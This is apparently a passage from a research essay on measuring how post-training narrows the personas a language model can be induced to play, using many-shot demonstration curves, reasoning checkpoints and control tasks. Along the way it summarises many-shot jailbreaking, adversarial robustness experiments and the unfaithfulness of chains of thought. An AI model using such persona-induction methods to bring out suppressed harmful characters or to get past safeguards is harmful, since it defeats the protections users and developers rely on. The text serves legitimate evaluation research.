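Averaging the NLLs of the separate chains instead gives a different number. Suppose nine chains in ten give the persona's answer a probability of 0.001 and one gives it 0.9. The true probability is about 0.09, an NLL of 2.4. The average NLL is 6.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.002.

The average of the NLLs is never below the true NLL. *RLP* (2025) proves that the two are equal only if the answer has the same probability after every chain. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the distribution of chains the model writes and the distribution of chains given that the answer is $a^*$. In the example, the gap is 3.8.

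This gap would distort the shape of a shot curve as well as its height, because it is largest when some chains are in character and others are not. The table keeps the two probabilities from the example and varies the share of chains in character.

| Chains in character | True NLL | Average of the chains' NLLs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 6.84 |
| 10% | 2.40 | 6.23 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 3.51 |
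| 90% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

As the share rises from zero to 10%, the true NLL falls by 4.5, but the average of the NLLs falls by only 0.7. Scoring a reasoning checkpoint with that average would make it look much more resistant than a predecessor that answers without reasoning first, for which the two measures are equal.

### How many chains

If a fraction *q* of chains is in character, the probability that none of *N* independent chains is in character is $(1-q)^N$. The table shows the number of chains needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one in character, and the number needed to estimate *q* with a standard error of 20% of its value.

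| Share in character | To see one | To estimate the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 225 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2,475 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 24,975 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues use one chain for a rough estimate and 32 for a better one. For a persona that appears in 1% of chains, 32 are far too few, because about 72% of the time none of them will be in character and the estimated NLL will be 6.9 instead of 4.6. If one is in character, the estimate drops to 3.5.

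Pooling over questions reduces the number of chains needed per question, but only for some scores. One chain per question gives an unbiased estimate of the average probability over questions. An average NLL takes the logarithm of each question's probability before averaging, so each probability must be accurate, which requires many chains per question. For reasoning checkpoints, it therefore makes sense to average probabilities over questions, as Bigelow and colleagues do, convert the result to log-odds, and rescore the predecessor in the same way. With 500 questions of similar difficulty, five chains each would be about enough to estimate a share of 1%.

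As with sampled answers, the sliding window saves little work here. Sampling 2,500 chains at each of eight lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, requires 20,000 chains. All of them should use the same sampling temperature.

Experimenters usually can't score a fixed answer after a closed model's hidden chain, but this matters less than it did for ordinary checkpoints. In the example, sampling the answer instead takes only about 14% more chains for the same precision, because each chain nearly determines the answer.

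### Demonstrations with and without reasoning

For a reasoning checkpoint, the experimenter has to decide whether to put any reasoning between the question and the answer in each demonstration.

Leaving reasoning out of the demonstrations gives both checkpoints exactly the same text, which is the simplest comparison, but it departs from the format that reasoning models learn in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a template in which the assistant writes its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. After dozens of demonstrations with no reasoning, a model trained on that template might skip its own reasoning or cut it short. The answer-only condition tests whether bare answers can influence a model that still reasons for itself, so the experimenter needs to record how often the model does reason.

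Adding neutral reasoning to the demonstrations restores the familiar format. Each demonstration could restate the questionnaire item and the two permitted answers without giving a motive for either. If the persona's curve then rises after fewer examples than it does with bare answers, the unfamiliar layout was probably delaying the rise. But because this reasoning doesn't lead to the answer, the model may learn to produce reasoning that has no effect on its answers.

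Demonstrations that include reasoning in character show the persona's motives as well as its answers, and they test whether the model will reason as the persona. Each one contains much more evidence than a bare answer, so the two evidence rates can't be compared. The predecessor should get the same demonstrations, with the reasoning as ordinary text. Harmful and harmless personas may also differ more here than with bare answers. DeepSeek-R1's training directly discouraged harmful reasoning, because its harmlessness reward covered the whole response, including the reasoning. Its helpfulness reward covered only the final summary.

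The source of the reasoning could also favour one checkpoint. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that models learned more from worked examples they had written themselves than from examples in the dataset or from a stronger model, even when some of the self-written answers were wrong. In a fair comparison, each checkpoint would write one set of demonstrations, and both checkpoints would be tested with both sets.

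Chung and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. They kept every question and answer in a set of geometry examples but replaced the reasoning in each with the reasoning from the first example. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B. They call these clear drops, but the percentages are consistent with a test of 479 questions, so the differences are probably 6 and 12 questions and could be chance. Swapping the reasoning this way would work better for personas, because in-character reasoning about one statement will often be absurd when applied to another.

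There is a further way to locate the effect. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, split the output into two stages, where *D* is the set of demonstrations and *x* is now the question alone:

$$p(a, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(a \mid x, z, D)$$

Researchers let the model write its chain of thought with the demonstrations in context, then removed them before it answered. An experimenter could measure the probability the model gives to the persona's answer after the same chains, with and without the demonstrations. If that probability stays high without them, the chain is maintaining the persona. If it drops sharply, the demonstrations were affecting the answer directly.

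### Whether examples help reasoning models at all

Guo and colleagues report that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" DeepSeek-R1's performance and advise users to state the problem directly. If this meant that reasoning models ignore or mishandle demonstrations in general, persona curves would be flat for reasons unrelated to personas.

Wang and colleagues found the same harm with high-quality examples. They gave Qwen3 models and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 one to three problems similar to the target, with worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On graduate-level science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%. Models often copied steps that didn't apply from a similar-looking problem. Removing the examples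 before the answer stage recovered only some of the loss.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found instead that a single example was best or nearly best for most of the DeepSeek-R1 models tested on the 2024 AIME, and that further examples rarely helped. The largest reported gain over direct prompting was 467%, which implies a score of at most 18% without the example. I suspect the example mostly fixed the output format. That would fit *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), which concludes that worked examples mainly align the output format in recent strong models.

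These experiments used few examples. Chung and colleagues went up to 128 and report that reasoning models gained from more of them on maths, while models without reasoning training were unstable and often got worse. Among the reasoning models were QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen3. Their accuracies for two models, in the original order of examples, show a less regular pattern:

| Task | Model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
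|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Detective stories | Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| Detective stories | GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Almost all of Qwen3-14B's accuracy gain on maths came between 64 and 128 examples, and its accuracy on the detective stories ended lower than it began. Neither curve looks anything like a power law, although accuracy is a poor measure for detecting one.

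The studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because a few examples may hurt performance and many more may restore it. The studies also differed in how examples were selected. Wang and colleagues retrieved the most similar problems, and Chung and colleagues found that, on reasoning tasks, the most similar examples led to worse results than dissimilar or unselected ones.

None of this predicts a flat persona curve, because the same copying from earlier examples could both lower a reasoning model's accuracy and make it take up a persona easily. Copying is a mistake in a maths problem, but on a questionnaire it produces the persona's answer.

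### More reasoning with the same examples

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied both the demonstrations and the amount of reasoning. In their many-shot condition, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini answered a maths question after a run of examples with wrong answers. The tasks were addition, multiplication and problems from the MATH benchmark. The sums used two-digit numbers according to the paper's text, but four-digit numbers according to its captions. The wrong answer in the examples was either 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven.

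In all nine combinations, the model gave the wrong answer more often when it saw more examples. For any fixed number of examples, this rate approached zero as the model reasoned more. But when the wrong answer was seven times the right one, the rate was low with very little reasoning, rose with more, and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first had too little computation to follow the pattern. Reasoning can therefore help a model follow its examples as well as reject them.

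Attack success stayed below 5% on one set of harmful requests but reached 25% on a reworded version. More reasoning gave no clear protection on the reworded set. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because they looked more closely at the answers the grader marked as violations and found that some contained nothing illicit.

These experiments differ greatly from a measurement of a persona curve. In the maths tasks, the model had instructions to ignore the marked span containing the examples, so rejecting them was the correct reading of the prompt. The examples also included text urging the wrong answer, which mixes demonstration with instruction. In one published chain of thought, written after 22 examples, the model raises 42 as a possible answer, returns to the instruction to ignore the span, and works out the product. A questionnaire prompt contains no such instruction,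 and a model asked to continue a conversation may have no reason to reject the character in it.

Zaremba and colleagues also measured the examples by token count rather than by number, fitted no exponent or intercept, and compared levels of reasoning within the same model rather than comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor. Their experiment therefore shows that longer reasoning can weaken the effect of examples, but it doesn't show how reasoning training changes the weights.

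The later paper *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning could also protect smaller open models, but that the protection depended heavily on the setting. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of a manipulated input are close to the training data. If that applied to personas, reasoning would protect a model better in its own chat format than in a transcript with unfamiliar speaker labels.

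### What reasoning could do to the curve

Suppose first that a chain of thought is just more text from the same mixture of characters. The persona would then write the chain exactly as often as it would have answered without reasoning. Its weight would stay the same, and the curve would move only if the characters answer differently after thinking. A change larger than that difference would need another explanation.

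Reasoning might lower the persona's prior. A chain of thought usually begins by considering what the user wants, which is typical of the Assistant, so the default character may gain a constant advantage at every prompt length. Reasoning might instead weaken each demonstration's influence, perhaps because the model relies more on its own analysis of the question than on the earlier answers. Or the chain of thought might identify the demonstrations as a pattern and give reasons not to follow it. This effect should grow with the number of demonstrations, because a long, uniform run is easier to identify than a short one.

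The table gives an invented example of each. The predecessor's log-odds are $-6 + \sqrt{n}$. A lower prior changes −6 to −9, and weaker evidence multiplies $\sqrt{n}$ by two-thirds. In the discounting example, a fraction *n*/(*n* + 64) of the chains reject the pattern and give the default character's answer.

| Probability of the persona's answer | *n* = 0 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 144 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
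| Predecessor | 0.0025 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Lower prior | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Weaker evidence | 0.0025 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Discounting | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Either a lower prior or weaker evidence can move the crossover point from 36 demonstrations to 81, so we have to use the start of the curve to tell them apart. Measuring a probability of 0.0001 there takes a very large number of chains. It is more practical to compare the log-odds with the predecessor's between 16 and 64 demonstrations, where a lower prior keeps the gap constant and weaker evidence widens it.

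Discounting bends the curve down, and the persona never reaches even odds. Neither the power law nor the Bayesian formula can produce a fall, so fitting either one to such a curve would give a high floor or a large α instead. Gemini's falling rates in the experiment by Liu and colleagues hint at such a bend, though a narrower persona could also explain them. The curve would also fall if the model handled long prompts badly, so the control task has to cover the same prompt lengths.

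Reading the chains is an incomplete way to look for discounting, because a chain can omit the influence of the examples. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models multiple-choice examples in which a black square marked the right option, then put the square beside a possibly wrong option in the final question. When the square changed a model's answer, the chain acknowledged its influence in 17% of cases for QwQ-32B-Preview, 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35% for a Gemini reasoning model. The highest rate among models without reasoning training was 3%. When the reasoning models did describe the pattern, they still followed it, so a remark about the examples isn't evidence of discounting unless the answer also departs from the pattern.

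Resampling gives a better test. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single chain can't show how a reasoning model reaches its decisions, and regenerates chains from chosen points to see which sentences affect the decision. It found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect. An experimenter could do the same with sentences where the model describes the demonstrations as a pattern, restarting each chain just before the sentence and keeping the continuations that omit it. If the persona's answer is no more common in those continuations, the sentence wasn't suppressing it.

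### The comparison nobody seems to have run

No one seems to have published a fit of an exponent, intercept, prior or evidence rate to a reasoning checkpoint and its predecessor. Chung and colleagues, for instance, report only accuracy, and their tasks involve no persona. Any claim about how reasoning training changes a persona's shot curve is therefore still a guess.

The DeepSeek checkpoints could show whether training to reason changes the persona curve. DeepSeek-V3-Base is the common base, DeepSeek-V3 is the instruction-tuned version, and R1-Zero and R1 are the reasoning versions. R1-Zero was trained from the base with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning, and was rewarded only for correct answers and for using the template. A difference between its persona curve and the base's would therefore come from training to reason. R1 was also trained on conversational data and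 with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, including one from a safety model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero would show the combined effect of these additions.

Chua and Evans compare DeepSeek's R1 and V3 because both models share a base. V3 isn't an earlier stage of R1, though R1's training reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. Their Qwen pair is less suitable because the reasoning model has 32 billion parameters and the other has 72 billion. The DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters, which makes them expensive to sample thousands of times. Olmo 3 has a similar set of base, RL-Zero, Instruct and Think checkpoints at a manageable size.

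Each checkpoint should answer with and without a chain of reasoning, using an empty reasoning section for the reasoning checkpoints and a request to reason first for the others. If the reasoning checkpoint resists the persona more even without a chain, the difference comes from the trained weights. If it resists more only when it reasons, the chain is responsible. Chung and colleagues ran part of this comparison on Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched off. With 128 examples, switching it off lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 73.1% to 65.8% on geometry and left it at 72.7% on the detective stories. But a comparison at one number of examples can't show whether reasoning changes the slope, because reasoning may help just as much with no examples.

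The panel should include harmless personas and reversed questionnaires, and the control task should use the same style of demonstrations as the persona task. Reasoning length should be recorded at every point, because the demonstrations can change it. Going from 16 to 128 examples shortened Qwen3-14B's reasoning on geometry by 24%. If reasoning also gets shorter on the questionnaire, the results at high example counts reflect less reasoning as well as more demonstrations. A second run with a fixed limit on reasoning length would show how much the shortening affects the curve.

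The order of the examples needs more care here than it does for one-word answers. Chung and colleagues shuffled each set of worked examples five times and found that, on reasoning tasks, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of examples grew. If persona demonstrations that include reasoning behave the same way, scores will be least certain for the longest prompts, where discounting should be easiest to see. Sampling more chains from one ordering won't reduce that uncertainty, so it is better to use more orderings with fewer chains each.

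## Turning the curves into a measure of narrowing

Suppose a persona takes 16 demonstrations to induce in a base checkpoint and 256 in a reasoning checkpoint trained from it. The sixteenfold increase measures narrowing only if it meets three requirements. It should be larger when post-training has made fewer characters inducible. It should not change when the model has only become better or worse at learning from examples of any kind. It should also stay about the same with a different panel of personas, prompt format or fitted curve.

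The last requirement means that two panels chosen in the same way should identify the same checkpoint as narrower. Individual personas can still give different figures, since post-training can suppress one character and leave another alone.

### Judging the candidates

The intercept has the most natural meaning, because it reflects how unlikely a persona is before the demonstrations have had much effect. It is also the number most easily changed by other factors, such as different speaker labels or sharper probabilities. Anil and colleagues even saw it rise for harmless answers that nobody was trying to suppress.

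A researcher couldn't predict whether narrowing should raise or lower the exponent. If post-training weakens every demonstration equally, the exponent doesn't change, but a few questionnaire items whose answers are hard to shift can lower it, and sharper probabilities can raise it.

A high floor would be the clearest sign of a lost character, since a persona whose NLL stays above 0.69 never reaches a probability of 50%. But the floor is the limit for infinitely many demonstrations, and a curve of realistic length is seldom enough to estimate it precisely.

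The crossover point works best, because uniform sharpening doesn't change it and the choice of formula hardly affects it when it falls within the measured range. But it rises when a model learns more slowly from examples of any kind, so it fails the second requirement unless the researcher corrects for this. Also, a persona that never reaches even odds has no measured crossover, only a lower bound such as "more than 128". Researchers can include such a bound in a median or a count, but not in an average.

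The spread of these numbers over a panel of personas also matters, because a single persona reveals little about the model's range. The spread of the intercepts is a poor guide because it doubles when all the model's scores double. The spread of the exponents is mostly noise when each exponent is uncertain. The spread of the logarithms of the crossovers is more useful because it stays the same when a general slowdown multiplies every crossover by four. For the same reason, it can't detect a change that makes every character harder to induce by the same factor, so it should be reported with a typical crossover.

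Typical values can also mislead. Here are invented crossovers for a panel of five personas:

| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Persona 3 | Persona 4 | Persona 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| After post-training | 2 | 4 | 16 | 120 | 400 |

The median is 16 in both rows, and the geometric mean rises only from 18 to 23. Yet 64 demonstrations are enough for all five personas before post-training and for three afterwards. That count is the most direct measure of a range. For a panel of *m* personas with crossovers $N^*_i$, the share within reach of *N* demonstrations is

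$$R(N) = \frac{\text{number of personas with } N^*_i \le N}{m}$$

Plotting *R* against *N* for each checkpoint shows the whole panel at once, and personas that never cross can stay in the calculation. The panel should include both directions of each trait. A model that already leans towards being interested in science has a crossover of zero for that persona, but it may need hundreds of demonstrations to play someone who finds science boring.

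### The control-task correction

The table uses invented numbers to show how to separate narrowing from a general loss of learning. Suppose the log-odds of a persona's answer after *N* demonstrations are $b + \gamma\sqrt{N}$, which is Bigelow and colleagues' formula with α = 0.5. The crossover is then $N^* = (-b/\gamma)^2$. A control task without a suppressed persona follows the same formula.

| Checkpoint | Persona: *b*, γ | Persona crossover | Control: *b*, γ | Control crossover | Persona ÷ control |
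|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −4, 1 | 16 | −2, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Instruction-tuned | −8, 1 | 64 | −2, 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Reasoning | −8, 0.5 | 256 | −2, 0.5 | 16 | 16 |

The persona's crossover rises fourfold at each step. In the first step, the control's crossover stays the same, so the rise is specific to the persona and counts as narrowing. In the second, the control's crossover also rises fourfold. The reasoning checkpoint gets half as much from every demonstration, whether or not it shows a character, so this rise reflects a loss of in-context learning rather than narrowing.

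A test at one prompt length would not show the difference. With 16 demonstrations, the probability of the persona's answer is 0.5 in the base checkpoint, 0.018 in the instruction-tuned one and 0.0025 in the reasoning one, so the persona appears to weaken at each stage.

On a logarithmic scale, the correction is a subtraction:

$$D = \log_2\frac{N^*_{\text{persona, after}}}{N^*_{\text{persona, before}}} - \log_2\frac{N^*_{\text{control, after}}}{N^*_{\text{control, before}}}$$

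*D*, measured in doublings, is 2 for the first step and 0 for the second. If reasoning training had halved γ for the persona alone, the control would have stayed at 4 and *D* for the second step would have been 2.

The subtraction works in this example because both tasks have the same exponent and the control's starting log-odds never change. Real data may violate either condition. Suppose instruction tuning raises the control's starting log-odds, *b*, from −2 to −1 but leaves the persona's curve unchanged. The control's crossover then falls from 4 to 1, and *D* is 2 even though the persona has not changed.

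A way round this is to correct only for the change in the control's evidence. With the square-root formula, the adjusted crossover is

$$N^*_{\text{adjusted}} = N^*_{\text{persona, after}}\left(\frac{\gamma_{\text{control, after}}}{\gamma_{\text{control, before}}}\right)^2$$

For the reasoning checkpoint, this gives 256 × 0.5² = 64, the same as for the instruction-tuned one. But the adjustment makes the measure sensitive to sharpening again. If post-training doubles all of a model's scores, every *b* and γ doubles and the crossovers stay the same, but the adjusted crossovers quadruple.

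Both versions are therefore worth calculating. When they disagree, the control's parameters usually show why. If its *b* and γ have grown by the same factor, sharpening is the likely cause and *D* is the better measure. If only *b* has changed, the adjusted crossover is better.

Different exponents cause a subtler error. If the persona's evidence grows with $\sqrt{N}$ but the control's grows with *N*, halving γ for both multiplies the persona's crossover by four and the control's by only two, so the persona's crossover spuriously doubles relative to the control's. Using a control whose curve has a similar shape to the persona's avoids most of this error.

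### Which control to use

The choice of control can determine the result. The instruction-tuned models that Sorensen and colleagues tested could still use examples to bring out a skill, but had lost some of their in-context steerability, the ability to override their expectations.

A persona task requires in-context steerability, and instruction tuning may weaken that ability in general as well as suppress particular characters. A researcher who used trivia as the control would miss the wider loss, because general learning would look intact, and would attribute the whole rise in a persona's crossover to suppressed characters. On a chemistry task with up to eight examples and no character involved, the average loss rose after instruction tuning from 8.4 to 12.9 in Gemma 3 12B and from 8.5 to 11.8 in Qwen3 14B, but hardly changed in Llama 3.1 8B. The task had only 59 test sequences, and overconfidence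 could account for much of the rise, but the result shows that a model can get worse at fitting an unfamiliar source without losing a character.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that post-training concentrates too heavily on tasks with a single right answer. That would make a model less flexible with all kinds of examples, so reporting the result as a narrower range of characters would be a mistake.

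It is therefore better to use two controls. Trivia can represent ordinary learning from examples, and the sentiment task with permuted labels that Bigelow and colleagues used can represent overriding an expectation. If the persona's crossover rises relative to both, it is reasonable to conclude that the persona has been suppressed. If it rises relative to trivia but only as much as the crossover for the permuted labels, the model has become harder to redirect in general.

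The permuted labels aren't a perfect control either, because post-training may also strengthen the ordinary meanings of "Positive" and "Negative". The labels' starting log-odds need checking in each checkpoint before anyone uses them in the correction.

### The case for the measure

Shot curves give a graded measure, while many tests give only a pass or fail. Dierking and colleagues, for example, count a question as steerable only if the model prefers the requested answer under both of two opposite instructions. If the probability of the requested answer fell from 0.95 to 0.55, the score wouldn't change. A crossover would probably have moved long before the probability fell that far.

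They also detect behaviour too rare to sample, such as the persona's answer in the worked example, which starts at a probability of 0.0003 in the instruction-tuned checkpoint. This requires exact probabilities, so the advantage mostly disappears for a reasoning checkpoint, where the researcher has to sample chains of thought.

Finally, measuring with demonstrations needs no training, so the weights stay as the developer left them. Fine-tuning a checkpoint on a character would also show how quickly it learns, but the new behaviour might come from the fine-tuning data. Demonstrations also supply information, so the result still needs a transfer test.

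### Objections and replies

A flat curve may mean that the model can play a part but doesn't. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document with dangerous instructions, outside any chat format and with no request to the Assistant, and it always changed the subject. Elsewhere in the post, they suggest that training a model never to write sexual content might work like a filter that screens the output but leaves the underlying simulation unchanged, though they don't attribute the document case to such a filter. A model with this kind of filter might represent a malign character well and still never give that character's answers.

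Narrowing is best defined by which personas a prompt can induce, leaving it as a separate question whether a missing persona reflects refusal or lost ability. One-word answers help to separate the two, because the researcher can compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and ignore any probability assigned to a disclaimer. Testing whether the model can recognise the persona's answers then shows whether it can still represent the persona. Harmless personas help most, since a model is unlikely to refuse to be gloomy or superstitious. This approach fails if every trait in the panel is harmful, because no score can then fully separate refusal from lost ability.

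Developers can also train on this kind of prompt, and if they do, a good score may show only that they trained for it. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the curve for insults with about 4,000 training examples, and nothing in their results suggests that the training erased what the model had learned about rude people.

Inducing the same persona in several ways helps distinguish narrowing from the effects of training against long runs of examples. The researcher can present the persona through chat turns, a plain transcript, a list of statements and a short description. If the description still induces the persona and the demonstrations don't, training against long runs of examples is a better explanation than narrowing. Developers could train against all four methods, but they have no obvious motive to do so for harmless characters. A model that resisted every method of inducing a gloomy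 poet would have become narrower in the relevant sense.

A panel of disapproved traits doesn't sample the range of characters. Even five personas drawn at random would give very little information. If a checkpoint could still play all five, it might have lost up to 45% of the characters on the list they were drawn from, at 95% confidence. With 32 personas the limit is 9%, and with 275, the number of roles that Lu and colleagues used, it is about 1%.

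Researchers can address this objection by drawing a large panel of personas at random from a published list before measuring anything. This takes little compute when answers are one word long, and it lets readers check what "range" means. The percentages still apply only to the list, and nobody has a list of all the characters a model might play. Similar personas also provide less information than independent ones, so 32 variants of a selfish persona don't count as 32 characters. Survey answers from real people, which Sorensen and colleagues used, would be a sensible addition because no researcher invented those characters.

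The last objection, that a finite curve can't show that a persona has gone, is correct. A researcher can only put a lower bound on the number of demonstrations needed to bring it out. Suppose the persona starts at log-odds of −8 and the curve rises by less than 0.2 over 128 demonstrations. Since $\sqrt{128}$ is 11.3, γ must be below 0.018, and the crossover is then at least about 200,000 demonstrations if the square-root formula holds that far. Even at ten tokens per demonstration, that is 2 million tokens. In practice, someone using the model through a prompt couldn't bring out such a persona, whether or not it survives in the weights.

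When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained their Llama 3.1 checkpoints on recognition questions, steerability rose from near zero to over 90%. Some of that may have been relearning, but such a large gain from brief training makes "out of reach" a more accurate description of the opposing view than "removed."

### Steerability indices

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) present a benchmark close to this measure in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. Their personas also come from the questionnaires that Perez and colleagues published. They put *k* statements, rather than example exchanges, in the system prompt under the heading "You abide by the following principles". They then ask the model whether it would say another statement about the same trait, and plot how far its answers move as *k* grows.

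For each trait, they turn the yes/no answers into a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that shows how likely the model is to express the trait. Each answer adds $2(c - 0.5)$ to one side of the distribution, where *c* is the confidence of the statement's label. A doubtful label with *c* = 0.5 adds nothing and a certain one adds 1. If *p* is the distribution without steering and $p_k^+$ the distribution after *k* statements in favour of the trait, the index is

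$$S_k^{+} = \frac{W(p, \hat p^{+}) - W(p_k^{+}, \hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+}, \hat p^{-})}$$

Here $\hat p^{+}$ and $\hat p^{-}$ are the distributions the model would have if every answer matched the trait or if every answer went against it, respectively. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A matching index, $S_k^-$, measures steering away from the trait.

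The formula is simpler than it looks. These distributions lie in order along the line from 0 to 1, and in that case the ordinary Wasserstein distance is the difference between their means. Writing μ for each mean gives

$$S_k^{+} = \frac{\mu_k^{+} - \mu}{\hat\mu^{+} - \hat\mu^{-}}$$

So the index is the change in the average score as a share of the full scale. Miehling and colleagues present it as relative to the model's baseline, and it does subtract the baseline, but it doesn't adjust for how far the score can move from there. If the full scale runs from about 0 to 1, a model that starts at 0.9 can score at most 0.1 for steering upwards and 0.9 for steering downwards.

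This may partly explain one of their main findings, that models are easier to steer away from traits than towards them. With one statement, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average index of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. Adding the two indices cancels the baseline and gives the distance between the steered positions, 0.78 of the scale. For IBM's Granite 7B, the sum is 0.21. A drop in this sum after post-training would be better evidence of narrowing than a drop in either index alone.

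The benchmark covers 32 traits in both directions, a much better panel than three dark traits and two kinds of nihilism, but it has two limitations for studying narrowing. All six models were instruction-tuned or chat versions, and a base checkpoint can't be expected to follow a list of principles. The index is also insensitive to changes in rare behaviour. If a persona's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the index is only 0.01, while the log-odds rise by 4.6.

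The index also has no control task. Miehling and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to steer and levelled off after fewer statements, and they suspect this is linked to the ability to learn from context. If they are right, a higher index may reflect better learning rather than a wider range of characters, the same confusion the control-task correction is meant to remove.

A number of statements can't be converted into a number of demonstrations. One statement moved Llama 3 8B Instruct by more than half of the scale in one direction, because a list of principles is an instruction and the model has been trained heavily to follow instructions. Running both tests on the same traits would still be useful. The index did not always rise with *k*, most clearly for Phi-3-medium, and Miehling and colleagues suggest that defences against many-shot jailbreaking might be part of the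 reason. A model with such a defence should resist long lists and long runs of examples but still respond to one or two statements.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) scores written text instead. The model produces statements as a persona, GPT-4 classifies each one as supporting the persona's stance or the opposite one, and the steerability score is the percentage that support the persona's stance. According to Miehling and colleagues, the scores were lower for incongruous personas, which have statistically unlikely combinations of traits. A panel of single-trait personas wouldn't reveal this loss, so some personas should combine traits that rarely occur together.

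### Selecting a character or building one

The meaning of a change in the curve also depends on what post-training does. Marks and colleagues hold that it selects among hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. In their formal statement, each training episode pairs an input *x* with a desired output *y*. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight, and the others lose it. On this view, demonstrations in a prompt continue the same process, and many-shot jailbreaking works because it supplies overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

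Taken literally, this makes post-training a shift in the starting log-odds:

$$b_{\text{after}} = b_{\text{before}} + \sum_t \ln\frac{P(y_t \mid x_t, \text{persona})}{P(y_t \mid x_t, \text{default character})}$$

Nothing in the sum affects γ, so the log-odds curves before and after post-training should be parallel.

The literal version, in which a training conversation counts for as much as a demonstration, can't be quite right. Undoing 10,000 conversations would then take about 10,000 demonstrations, or more if later demonstrations add less, yet models that have been through far more training than that cross over within 128 demonstrations. Either a training conversation has much less effect through the weights than a demonstration has through the context, or the conversation is evidence about the Assistant in general while the demonstration is evidence about who is speaking now. Marks and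 colleagues also think that treating fine-tuning as pure Bayesian updating is too strong. They cite studies that found that a small share of internal features, under 1% in one case, exist only after post-training.

The construction view holds that post-training makes a character that wasn't there before. It seems not to have been stated as fully anywhere, but parts of it appear in several places. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes character training as changing a model's weights to create a stable base persona, and adds that the public literature had barely explored it by mid-2026. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues describes a scenario in which heavy reinforcement learning gradually distorts the Assistant until it no longer resembles any pretrained character, though it descends from one, much as a bat's wing descends from a forelimb.

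*LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a position in between. It argues that most developers specified some behaviour, such as being cheerful and helpful, and left the base model to infer what kind of person acts like that. The persona would then be made of traits the base model had already learned, though it might combine them in a new way.

The predictions below follow from the mechanisms, because neither view comes with published predictions for shot curves across checkpoints. Construction has two cases, depending on what happens to the other characters.

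| | Selection | New character beside the old ones | New character made by reworking the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting log-odds of other personas | Rise if they resemble the Assistant, fall if they don't | Fall by a similar amount for all | Fall, in no obvious order |
| Evidence rate, corrected for the controls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower |
| Highest probability reached | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower |
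| Base checkpoint after many demonstrations of the Assistant | Matches the post-trained Assistant on new topics | Falls short | Falls short |

The lower priors that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fit either of the first two columns. A study needs personas at varying distances from the Assistant to tell the two apart. Selection should make an earnest librarian easier to induce and a pirate harder, so the crossovers should spread out. If a new character has crowded out all the others, both should become harder to induce.

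Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning made Gemma and Llama better at predicting individual people's preferences between chatbot answers. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.6% for Gemma and from 36.0% to 39.5% for Llama. Selection could explain the gains, because people who rate chatbots may share some of the Assistant's tastes. But Qwen's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 46.3%, and training to please such raters would explain the gains equally well.

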